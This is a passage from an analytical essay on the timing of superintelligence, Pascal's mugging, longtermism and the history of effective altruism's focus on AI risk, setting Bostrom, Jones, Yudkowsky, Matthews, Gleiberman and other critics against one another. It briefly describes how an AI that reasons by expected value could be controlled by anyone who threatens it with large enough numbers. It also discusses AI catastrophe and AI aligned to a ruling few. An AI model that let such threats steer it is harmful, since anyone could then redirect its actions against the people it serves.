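Part of this difference comes from Bostrom's unrealistic assumption that everyone has the same death rate at every age. As a result, 2.5% of people die each year in his model, whereas his figure of 170,000 deaths a day adds up to about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the people alive. Most people have decades before their risk of death becomes high, so far fewer would die during a short wait than he assumes. With a death rate of 0.8%, the launch point falls from 19% to about 6%, and someone who starts at a 20% risk should wait roughly a decade instead of eight months. So even people who care only about living longer have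 more reason to wait than Bostrom suggests.

They would also disagree with one another about when to launch. The same formula implies that someone with five years left to live should accept a 65% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to hurry. He argues that if society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is probably even earlier.

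### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Once AGI exists, safety researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work, so Bostrom expects a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year before it arrives. The rate then rises to 70% a year for nearly four months and falls to 25% a year for the following year. Research therefore cuts the risk by 23% in the five years before AGI, and cuts what remains by 48% in the first 1.3 years after it.

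If a decision-maker in this scenario could reach AGI immediately, and the risk started at either 20% or 50%, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk started at 50%, it would have fallen to about 26% by launch.

The plan depends on a guess about how much researchers would learn from a finished AGI, and on whether its owners would be willing to stop. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead taking extra precautions, but he notes that leads now last only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore probably need an agreement between rivals, and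 rushing to AGI leaves them less time to negotiate one.

### What else do living people want?

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that people alive today want more than long, pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours delay but concern for ageing parents favours speed. He thought AI could help people understand the world, and that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had put off.

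His answer about families is reasonable, but his answer about the world ending is less convincing. A living person's wish for humanity to survive is as much their own as a wish to live to 1,000, so a person-affecting view that takes people's preferences seriously would have to count that wish too.

Another reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years, which cuts the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. People would expect to live about 1,008 years instead of 1,120. So even a fairly small concern for humanity's future is enough to overturn the case for haste.

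It isn't clear how many people care only about those now alive. One commenter pointed to falling birth rates and weak climate policy as signs that people care mostly about those already alive. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), thinks most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Neither offers a survey about this trade. Häggström also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Bostrom told Kulveit, who had raised a similar worry, that analysing the trade-offs can be useful whoever makes the decision.

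Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, compared Bostrom's perspective to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to live longer. He added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim hopes of immortality. If success meant 1,400 years of life, a 3% chance would have been enough. Bostrom answered that voters and governments often care about even fewer people than his paper covers, since they give little weight to foreigners.

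Bostrom also said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own considered position. He regards it as one possible part of a more complicated morality, like one caucus in a parliament, and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. Häggström calls this kind of framing a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless advice and then disown it. That seems too harsh, because Bostrom states the restriction in his title and denies that his analysis supports any particular policy. But Habryka was right that some of the paper's most memorable sentences, including the one that calls surgery the appropriate analogy, leave out the condition they depend on.

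### A few very long lives

Bostrom notes that the risk in his first model can also mean the share of people who die. If a launch killed 97% of humanity and gave everyone else 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than 40. A reader in the LessWrong discussion called this deal horrible and argued that Bostrom's original gamble was worse. With eight billion people alive, the deal would leave 240 million survivors to continue humanity, while the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody.

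Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same. He also pointed out that some people object to such unequal outcomes. Both are good reasons to reject the deal, but they are also reasons not to judge a launch by average life expectancy alone.

The first calculation depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years, which Bostrom admitted he had picked somewhat arbitrarily. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would fall from 97% to 33%. The exact figure matters much less in his later models, because at a 3% discount rate even a billion-year life is worth only about 33 years. It matters more whether people need superintelligence to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that if other medical advances were about to cut age-related decline by 90%, a delay of 50 years might make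 sense.

Some outcomes could be worse than death. One commenter feared that powerful people would align AI to themselves and use it to keep everyone else in servitude. The long lives that Bostrom promises would make this worse, because someone who lives for 1,400 years could spend nearly all of them under the same dictatorship.

### Jones's comparison of growth and survival

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in which the main benefit is wealth. In *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), he asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when to stop it. As Bostrom summarises the model, a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction.

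A simplified version shows why the answer depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 8% a year, carries a 1% annual risk of death, and people value a year of life at five times a year's consumption. Running it for another year gains 8% of a year's consumption, while the expected loss of life is worth 5%, so it is worth continuing. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and life matters more, so the planner should stop when a year of life is worth eight times a year's consumption.

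If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, that happens after about 37 years, when people are 20 times richer and have run a 31% risk of extinction. Under another standard formula, in which wellbeing approaches a ceiling, it happens after about five years, when people are 50% richer and have run a 5% risk.

Jones also finds that the risk worth taking is much greater if AI reduces deaths from other causes. The planner is then risking years of life to gain more years of life, which don't lose value as people get richer. This supports Bostrom's focus on longevity. Someone who expects AI to make everyone rich but doubts that it will greatly extend life has a much weaker reason to accept the risk.

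Neither model rules out a pause. Tom Houlden's ‘The AI Dilemma’ (2024) extends Jones's model to include safety progress and pauses. Houlden later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### Safety research under both views

People who want a short delay and people who want a long one both gain from faster safety research. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with a starting risk of 50%, raising the rate of safety progress from 10% to 50% a year shortens the best delay from 9.4 years to 3.9 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 3%. Jones has argued that society appears to be spending too little on AI safety, even from a selfish perspective.

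The agreement can break down when someone else decides whether to launch. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people should accept more. Suppose a developer will launch at any risk below 44%, the limit with a 3% discount rate. At a risk of 60%, the developer holds back. If a new safety technique then halves the risk to 30%, the developer launches, and the chance of an AI catastrophe rises from zero to 30%. A longtermist who shares such a technique therefore also has to consider how much risk its users will accept.

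## Is the case for AI a Pascalian wager?

Bostrom's timing models consider risks of 5% to 80%. A single donor or researcher has a much smaller effect on the risk, and nobody expects one career to change it by a whole percentage point. Critics say that longtermists rescue their case by multiplying a tiny chance of success by the value of an enormous future, and that the same reasoning would make them hand their money to a madman.

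### The mugger's arithmetic

In his 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes high, and 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger.

The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number is so large that it outweighs the low probability. In a common formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, so a thousand extra bits make it about 10³⁰¹ times less likely. But a number with far more than 301 zeros can be written in a few symbols, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky feared that an AI built to calculate this way would let such threats override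 everything else. He had no satisfactory solution, but he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Blaise Pascal a deal for his wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day, and he puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 days (10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶) in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

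If the payment is *c* and the promise has probability *p*, any prize larger than *c*/*p* makes paying worthwhile. When value has no upper limit, such a prize always exists. Philosophers call accepting this result fanaticism. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of a large enough prize to any modest but certain good.

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal has a good defence, which is that the mugger is much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. If the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise never helps the mugger. Karnofsky's 2011 argument worked in roughly this way. That assumption is sensible when the mugger offers money, because he probably isn't rich. It is harder to defend when he offers magic, because anyone who can create a quadrillion happy days may find it no harder to create a thousand quadrillion.

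A later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, involves no magic. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint, and argues from plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action affects it. This argument is much closer to the reasoning that critics accuse longtermists of.

### Matthews at Google

The journalist Dylan Matthews brought the accusation to a wide public in August 2015, in a Vox article about a conference of effective altruists he had attended at Google's offices in Mountain View. NextBillion published an excerpt as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). Matthews knew the movement mainly for its work on global health and animals, and was surprised to find most people at the conference talking about AI.

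When Matthews questioned the focus on AI risk, a common reply was that even a very small chance of reducing it outweighs global poverty, because 10⁵² future people are at stake. In his response, extracted in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), Matthews imagined a wizard who says that humanity will go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. He argued that if a tiny chance of saving 10⁵² people is enough to justify work on AI risk, it also justifies paying the wizard.

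Matthews also complained that the probabilities were invented. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would save 10³⁵ lives in expectation, or by something like 10⁻⁶⁶, which would save practically nobody. He didn't believe anyone could tell which figure was right.

Scott Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that Matthews's lower figure, 10⁻⁶⁶, is far too small to be a serious estimate. He imagined a researcher who wins the lottery twice and then, when about to switch on a dangerous AI, is swept up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists at the same moment. He put the chance of all this, plus a tied presidential election, at about 10⁻⁶⁵, which is ten times Matthews's figure.

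Alexander was right about the number, but his reply doesn't remove the difficulty. With 10⁵² lives at stake, if a $1,000 donation cuts the risk by more than about 1 in 10⁵³, it saves more lives in expectation than spending the money on bednets. Almost any estimate a sane person could suggest is larger than that, so nearly every project that claims to prevent extinction would beat bednets, which was Matthews's point about the wizard.

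Ryan Carey objected in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* that MIRI had rejected this kind of argument years earlier, and that Yudkowsky had presented Pascal's mugging as a puzzle, not as advice. But a commenter who had also been at the conference confirmed that people there used the argument. Matthews's criticism was fair to the people he met, though it didn't refute the better case for prioritizing AI risk.

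### Which probability is small?

That better case starts from the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which many people who work on AI put at several per cent or more. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that people plan around such chances all the time. It puts the chance of extinction within ten years at about 1%, and notes that roughly 1% of Americans are in prison at any moment.

Yudkowsky has long refused to defend his work by appealing to a tiny chance of success. In *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*, he rejected any argument for his institute that put its chance of saving the world at 1 in 2,000 or less. He thought that if every known project had odds that bad, people should look for a better one.

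Yudkowsky also warned that sceptics can invent numbers. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, he describes how the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky saw no physical reason for a figure as low as 10%, and suspected that Fermi would have said 1% if he had foreseen Rabi's answer.

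The chance that one person's contribution prevents the catastrophe is far smaller. The 2017 scores from 80,000 Hours implied a chance of about 1 in 300,000 for someone entering the field. Yudkowsky accepts that an extra dollar raises the probability of success only very slightly, because the same is true of any large project that either succeeds or fails. He would call the reasoning Pascalian only if the whole project had a tiny chance of success.

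Alexander calculated in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of humanity is worth about 7,000 present lives, which would cost around $30 million to save through GiveWell's charities. Paying $1 million for that chance would therefore be worthwhile even for someone who ignores future generations, though paying $100 million would not. He doubted that longtermists would ever ask for $30 million for a one-in-a-million chance, because nobody can reliably calculate such small probabilities and that much money could probably do more good elsewhere.

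His figures also help to show when an argument becomes Pascalian. Greaves and MacAskill's illustration of a 1-in-100,000 chance for $1 billion equals $100 million for a one-in-a-million chance, about three times Alexander's price. A donor could justify paying that by valuing the future at two or three times as much as everyone alive today. If $30 million bought only a one-in-a-trillion chance, the donor would have to value the future at a million times as much. The donor would then be relying on the size of the future to make up for a probability that nobody can estimate.

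A commenter on *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* thought the essay addressed the wrong probability. The commenter doubted instead that the future will contain septillions of people, and argued that a high risk from AI makes such a future less likely and so strengthens the charge against strong longtermism. The commenter is right that a 10% risk this century isn't enough to support calculations with 10⁵² lives, which also assume that the dangerous period will end. But the objection doesn't affect Alexander's calculation, because its 7,000 lives are those of people who already exist.

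### Voters and pilots

People often act on one-in-a-million chances, and neither they nor others usually see this as a case of Pascal's mugging. For example, Carey quotes an estimate by Wiblin that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a 1-in-100,000 and a 1-in-10-million chance of swinging the result.

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds examples from safety engineering. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million crashes fatally as a result. Airlines still make pilots rehearse engine failures, and passengers are glad they do. The author therefore proposes that people should not worry about Pascal's mugging at all when a probability is above one in a million.

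The comparison shows that a small individual chance is not enough to make an effort irrational. It gives weaker support to a particular donation to AI safety, for three reasons.

Unlike the odds for AI safety, the odds in aviation and elections come from records and models. A commenter on the essay suggested that even a one-in-a-trillion chance is respectable if it comes from, for example, good astronomical data, while a Pascalian probability is one that somebody made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The author agreed that this matters but preferred to lower the estimate and then use it as normal. Either way, a figure for AI safety deserves less trust than a figure for engine failures.

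Aviation safety also differs from AI safety because there are many flights, while superintelligence may arrive only once. A precaution that prevents one crash per million flights will prevent about ten in ten million flights, and the chance that it prevents none is around 1 in 22,000. If all the work on AI safety cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, there is a 99% chance that the entire field makes no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, though a 1% chance of saving everyone is still well worth having.

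Finally, AI safety work can backfire, as critics of the OpenAI grant feared, whereas a vote for a candidate can only help that candidate, and rehearsing an engine failure is very unlikely to cause one. When the chance of helping is one in a million, a slightly larger chance of doing harm makes the work a bad bet.

### Ways to refuse the mugger

The simplest response is to ignore very small probabilities, but it is hard to choose a cut-off. Yudkowsky won't take on long-term projects with odds of 1 in 2,000, while *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager* warns against dismissing risks above about 1 in 10,000, and the aviation essay goes down to 1 in a million. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled threshold but admits that some arbitrariness remains.

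Any threshold also gives different answers depending on how one divides up a decision. By the aviation essay's rough estimate, crossing a British road without looking carries about an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who ignores every risk below 1 in 10,000 would never look. Over 60 years of daily crossings, that person would have about a 16% chance of being seriously hurt. Similarly, AI safety work as a whole may exceed the threshold while each individual donation to it falls below.

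Another option is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose no outcome can be worth more than 100 billion happy lives, or about 2.5 quadrillion happy days. At odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's best offer is then worth a quarter of a day, so Pascal can keep his wallet, which is worth one day. The drawback is that in a civilisation so large that it had almost reached the ceiling, a disaster that killed a billion people would hardly count, even though each victim would lose as much as anyone does today.

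Risk aversion gives extra weight to bad results, so a risk-averse donor can prefer a reliable benefit to a gamble with a higher expected value. But a donor who wants to avoid achieving nothing may choose to save fewer people in expectation to be surer of having saved someone, which looks more like concern for the donor's own record than for the people in danger.

The last option is to accept fanaticism, which *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging?* describes as multiplying one's best estimates and paying if the result is favourable. This policy needs no arbitrary threshold or ceiling, but its followers have to pay the mugger, and anyone who tells them a story with big enough numbers can control what they do.

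Philosophers at Rethink Priorities, a research group that compares causes, examine a more radical alternative called contractualism. On this theory, an act is wrong if one can't justify it to each person affected, and small claims from many people don't add up to outweigh one person's large claim. In their example, Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and 200 other people have a 1% chance each. A contractualist would probably save Amy, even though saving the others instead would prevent two deaths on average rather than half of one.

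They conclude that contractualists should generally favour bednets over tiny reductions in everyone's risk of extinction. This is a strong objection to a donation that lowers each person's risk by one in a million. It is much weaker against a treaty that cuts everyone's risk from 10% to 5%, because each person would have a large claim of their own.

### What risk aversion does to the ranking

In 2023, Rethink Priorities also modelled the effect of risk aversion. It compared malaria nets and campaigns for farmed animals with twelve hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk. It counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, so that the results would not depend on the far future.

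For a donor who only maximises expected value, the break-even point was fairly low. A project had to cut existential risk by more than 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion to be ten times as good as malaria nets. Lifland's figures, a 0.1-point reduction for $3 billion, would meet that threshold, but later donations would fall short if Todd is right that they do 10 to 100 times less good.

The researchers then assumed that the donor was slightly averse to making no difference or making things worse. The table compares three of the projects with the animal campaigns and the nets. The amounts are years of healthy human life, or the equivalent for hens, per $1,000.

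| Use of money | Chance of any effect | Chance that the effect is harmful | Healthy years per $1,000 | For a slightly risk-averse donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot with a large payoff | 20% | 45% | 806 | Worse than doing nothing |
| Likely to have an effect, but it could go either way | 90% | 45% | 422 | Worse than doing nothing |
| Reliable project | 90% | 10% | 844 | Still worth doing |
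| Campaigns to free hens from cages | Assumed, if hens are sentient | Assumed small | 1,132 | Still worth doing |
| Malaria nets | Assumed | Assumed small | 19 | Still worth doing |

The long shot and the reliable project have nearly the same expected value, but only the reliable one remains valuable under this kind of risk aversion. Even so, low levels of it brought most of the plausible reliable projects to within a factor of ten of malaria nets. The figure for hens depends on how much their suffering counts, and falls to 73 if it is assumed to count for less.

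Risk aversion can also favour work on extinction, if the donor mainly wants to avoid a terrible outcome for the world rather than a wasted donation. In the model, this kind of risk aversion raised existential risk projects relative to the other causes, but not enough to put most plausible projects clearly ahead of the hen campaigns. Being risk-averse therefore doesn't by itself determine whether someone should fund AI safety.

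All twelve projects are hypothetical, and the researchers chose the probabilities by judgement. The model is therefore poor evidence about whether AI safety beats malaria nets, but it shows that the chance that a project backfires can matter more than the size of the risk it addresses. Arguments about Pascal's mugging usually leave out that chance.

### What have later events vindicated?

In September 2026 Berger told Smith how his organisation had justified its early interest in AI when other people found it weird. He recalled the reasoning as "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome", which was enough to deserve attention. The probability was not very low, although the reasoning sounds like the mugger's pitch. In 2016 Karnofsky publicly estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, about the chance that Rabi refused to call remote.

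In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) called it extremely obvious that he had been wrong in 2015. He had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he had distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He now takes the wilder predictions of people who foresaw rapid progress much more seriously, though he doesn't believe all of them. He works for Coefficient Giving, so he is no longer an outside critic.

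Rapid progress in AI is evidence in favour of the people who predicted it. Suppose that in 2015 one forecaster gave such progress a 10% chance and another gave it 0.1%, and that they seemed equally credible. Now that it has happened, the odds are 100 to 1 that the first had the better model. Matthews notes that similar speculation has gone badly wrong elsewhere, so this is a reason to trust their forecasts about AI, not futurists in general.

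The forecasters were right about how fast AI would advance. No catastrophe has happened so far, but that is little evidence of whether the risk was 1% or 20%, because most of the danger was expected to come from systems more powerful than today's.

Forecasting AI correctly also doesn't prove that the donations helped. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one sceptic argued that companies would have studied how their models work anyway, because customers don't want a black box. Others replied that effective altruists had helped to staff government safety institutes and independent testing groups, and that work is more useful when it happens sooner, even if it would have happened eventually. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face gives them some support, because OpenAI turned to a group that Coefficient Giving had helped to start.

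Another commenter raised the more serious possibility that early concern about AI safety started the race sooner and sped it up by drawing in the founders of leading companies and helping OpenAI get started. If that effect was large, the first donors were right that AI would be enormously important but still made it more dangerous. Their bet would then resemble the long shot in the table, which has a high calculated expected value but nearly even odds of doing harm if it has any effect.

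## Was the turn to AI driven by argument, or by a few founders and donors?

In 2015, Matthews was surprised that a movement he knew for its work on malaria was talking mostly about AI. Many journalists have since described a drift in which idealistic students took their calculations to an extreme, discovered Bostrom, received money from Silicon Valley and lost interest in the poor. In a more flattering story, thoughtful sceptics examined the case for focusing on AI and were persuaded.

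In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, argues instead that the founders cared about AI and the rest of transhumanism from the start. Transhumanism is the project of using technology to overcome the biological limits of human life. In her view, the founders talked to the public about poverty and to committed members about the far future, and outsiders mistook the public message for the whole movement.

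| History | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Drift | The founders' early writings are about poverty, and AI appears only after technology donors arrive |
| Persuasion | People argue against prioritising AI on the record, then change their minds when the arguments or evidence change |
| There from the start | The founders write about existential risk before or while they promote poverty charities, and discuss how much to tell newcomers |

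### What the founders were writing

Gleiberman read the movement's websites and forums for four years without taking part. She did no interviews, because she expected members to be more candid with one another than with her. She selected 4,836 of over 12,000 texts for her study. These texts show that several people who built the poverty side of the movement already had ties to Bostrom's ideas.

| Person | Role in effective altruism | Early interest in existential risk or transhumanism |
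|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Launched Giving What We Can, which asks members to pledge a tenth of their income, in 2007 | Met Bostrom in 2003, was working with him by 2004, and was a researcher at his institute in 2007 |
| Nick Beckstead | Co-founded the pledge group's first American chapter in 2010 | Was writing about existential risk the same year; his work on it won a contest at Bostrom's institute |
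| William MacAskill | Co-founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 | Listed existential risk as a cause in forum posts from 2010 |
| Robert Wiblin | Ran the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2013 to 2015 | Blogged about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's ideas from 2009 |
| Pablo Stafforini | Helped MacAskill research *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction to the movement | Founded the Argentine branch of Bostrom's World Transhumanist Association in 2003 |

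Bostrom helped design the first logo of Giving What We Can. The two groups also shared a method. Ord credits Jason Matheny with introducing him to the health statistics he used to compare charities, and by 2006 Matheny was arguing that preventing extinction was the most cost-effective way to save lives. Gleiberman's companion paper, *Effective Altruism* (2023), quotes a 2002 appeal from the Singularity Institute, published five years before GiveWell existed: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?"

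These dates rule out the simplest version of the drift story, in which the Oxford founders began with global health and only later became interested in existential risk. But their early interest in existential risk doesn't mean they put AI first. Ord's original pledge committed members to fighting poverty in developing countries, and 80,000 Hours still treated AI as one example within its third-ranked cause in 2014. Gleiberman gathered texts by following links from prominent people and organisations, so her collection is good evidence that the concern existed but poor evidence of how many leaders ranked AI first, or when.

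MacAskill's record is consistent with either explanation. In 2022 he said that he had taken a long time to accept longtermism and that the thought of helping unknown future people had not moved him at first. Gleiberman finds this misleading, given MacAskill's early posts, but someone can list a cause as promising for years before feeling moved by it. In 2012 MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers tended to start with poverty or animals and often came to accept the arguments about existential risk. Gleiberman treats this as part of a recruitment strategy, but MacAskill could also have written it simply because he had watched his friends change their minds.

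### What they told newcomers

Gleiberman has firmer evidence that some leaders deliberately emphasised poverty in public. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing under a pseudonym, told a student that the group's most committed members were heavily interested in existential risk, as were perhaps 10% to 15% of members overall. The leader thought the new careers organisation was right to talk publicly about "lives saved" while letting committed members hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it brought people to what he called "the actual plot". Two years later he argued that sending money to Africa was the only cause that could be the movement's public face. Scott Alexander, who supported AI charities, agreed that people should be "kind of quiet" about AI in public.

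They were saying this on open websites, though, and the movement did not hide its interest in AI. In July 2013 Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, published *Four focus areas of effective altruism*, which ordered the areas roughly by how large and visible they seemed. Poverty came first, followed by efforts to build the movement, the far future, and animal suffering. The two organisations he named under the far future were MIRI and Bostrom's institute. An early *EA Handbook* reprinted the list, along with an essay on preventing human extinction by Beckstead, Matt Wage and Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about poverty had inspired much of the movement.

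Most people who saw a talk about malaria nets did not read far enough to learn the leaders' views about the far future, and members disagree about whether that was fair to them. Kulveit, who joined in 2016, went to a conference in Oxford to find out what the leaders really thought. He agreed with them about the far future, but the gap between their views and their publicity made him uneasy, and he compared it, "with some exaggeration", to a conspiracy or a church. Another member, who had joined because of GiveWell's charities and took years to accept longtermism, said he never felt duped.

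### Leaders first, then money

One long-standing member recalls that the shift came from the leaders. In this recollection, a minority of ordinary members, many from the LessWrong forum, had always thought AI supremely important, but the view was much more common among staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism. From about 2015, its supporters won over other leaders one by one. This is the memory of one person who had stopped following closely by then, but it fits the dates in 80,000 Hours' rankings and Karnofsky's reversal in 2016.

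The three histories therefore describe different people. Ord and Beckstead had the concern from the start. Karnofsky and Berger were persuaded, in public and over several years. Many ordinary members and donors experienced a drift. By one count, global health's share of effective altruist funding fell from nearly 100% in 2012 to 54% in 2022. Gleiberman's account is right about the Oxford founders but doesn't explain Karnofsky, who began as a critic and later controlled far more money than anyone in Oxford.

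Technology donors were also present early. Jaan Tallinn co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, and the investor Peter Thiel gave the keynote at an effective altruism summit in 2013. But Dustin Moskovitz, the largest donor, came to effective altruism through GiveWell, has said he is not a longtermist, and funded AI safety after his advisers had changed their minds. His case does not fit the idea that billionaires imposed AI on a movement focused on poverty. Donors' money explains why the field grew so fast after 2016, and why its ideas became so hard to avoid, much better than it explains the original turn to AI.

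### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe?

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who worked in the field. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp was at the Cambridge centre when they wrote *Democratising Risk*. Cremer and Kemp (2021) accept that studying global catastrophes is vital, but think the existing methods are not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm.

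Cremer and Kemp mainly criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach". In the book version (2024), they object that it defines an existential catastrophe as the loss of a vast amount of future value, and measures that value by utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist standards that most people do not share. A peaceful civilisation that chose never to leave Earth or build superintelligence could count as a catastrophe under this definition. Cremer and Kemp call it undemocratic for a few researchers to make that judgement for humanity, especially when their approach suits elites who are adding to the danger. The objection is stronger because funding is concentrated, so a researcher who rejects the approach has few other places to apply.

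One reply is that every field attracts people with unusual values. Longtermists are over-represented in the study of extinction, but people with other moral views are over-represented almost everywhere else, and this could be a sensible division of labour. That division works well for choosing research topics but less well once the researchers advise governments, because a decision to build superintelligence, or never to build it, binds people who had no part in the research.

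The objection also weakens the case for settling space more than the case for preventing extinction, since people don't have to be transhumanists to want eight billion people to stay alive. It is strongest against calculations in which possible lives around other stars outweigh everything else.

### The ideological charges

The philosopher Alice Crary goes further in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), arguing that longtermism succeeded because it suits the economic system that produces the dangers it warns about, not because its moral reasoning is good. She writes that longtermists add up wellbeing from an abstract point of view, which blinds them to injustices that can be understood only through their history. It also steers them towards technical fixes and away from movements that threaten the rich. Ord, for example, thinks environmental damage is more likely to lead to extinction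 through political instability than directly. Crary sees no reason why that should make it less urgent than AI, unless AI merely looks easier to address with the tools longtermists already have.

Crary supports the charge by pointing out that MacAskill's and Ord's books consider clean energy and emissions agreements but not deeper social change. She also cites the movement's ties to FTX, whose charitable fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy. MacAskill advised the fund and had links to both organizations. These ties show a conflict of interest, but they came too late to explain why AI topped 80,000 Hours' list in 2016. Harmony with the economic system also can't explain why AI gained on global health, because distributing malaria nets is compatible with that system too.

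Émile Torres, a former longtermist who spent several months at the Cambridge centre, calls longtermism a secular religion in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021). Torres argues that it appeals to wealthy people because it excuses them from worrying much about poverty or climate change and makes them feel morally better for attending to AI. Torres cites Tallinn's statement that climate change is not an existential risk unless there is a runaway scenario, and Thiel's complaint that people think too much about the climate and too little about AI. Torres also notes that the Centre for Effective Altruism and Bostrom's institute shared offices in Oxford, and reports that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects under pressure from longtermists.

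Crary and Torres both point to a passage in Beckstead's thesis that suggests saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries innovate more. That conclusion does follow from ranking people by their effect on the distant future, and it is a good reason to be wary of doing so. But longtermists have not generally acted on it, and the largest grant from the movement's largest funder was for malaria nets.

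In 2024 Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, grouped transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that the same ideals drive the race to build AGI. They also made an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against a description of what it is for, and nobody can write one for a machine that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a defined purpose.

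Grouping the movements together explains why the same names appear in their histories, but it hides how much they disagree. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) contrasts MIRI, which expects AI progress to end in catastrophe, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who sees technology as a source of moral progress, and with DAIR, Gebru's institute, which treats technology as political and dependent on its setting. MIRI is closer to Gebru than to Andreessen on whether companies should be racing to build AGI today.

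MIRI's history also fits poorly with Gleiberman's claim that effective altruism is a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that talk of danger makes AGI seem inevitable and attracts money to build it, and she cites a 2002 strategy paper in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised his allies to stress safety to win public support. But Yudkowsky's turn to safety has its own documented history, and it ended with MIRI demanding that development stop. Gleiberman's best evidence that MIRI supports her claim is a 2018 remark by Soares that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by it. MIRI still hopes for the transhumanist future, then, but it is no longer helping anyone reach it faster.

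### Is AGI inevitable?

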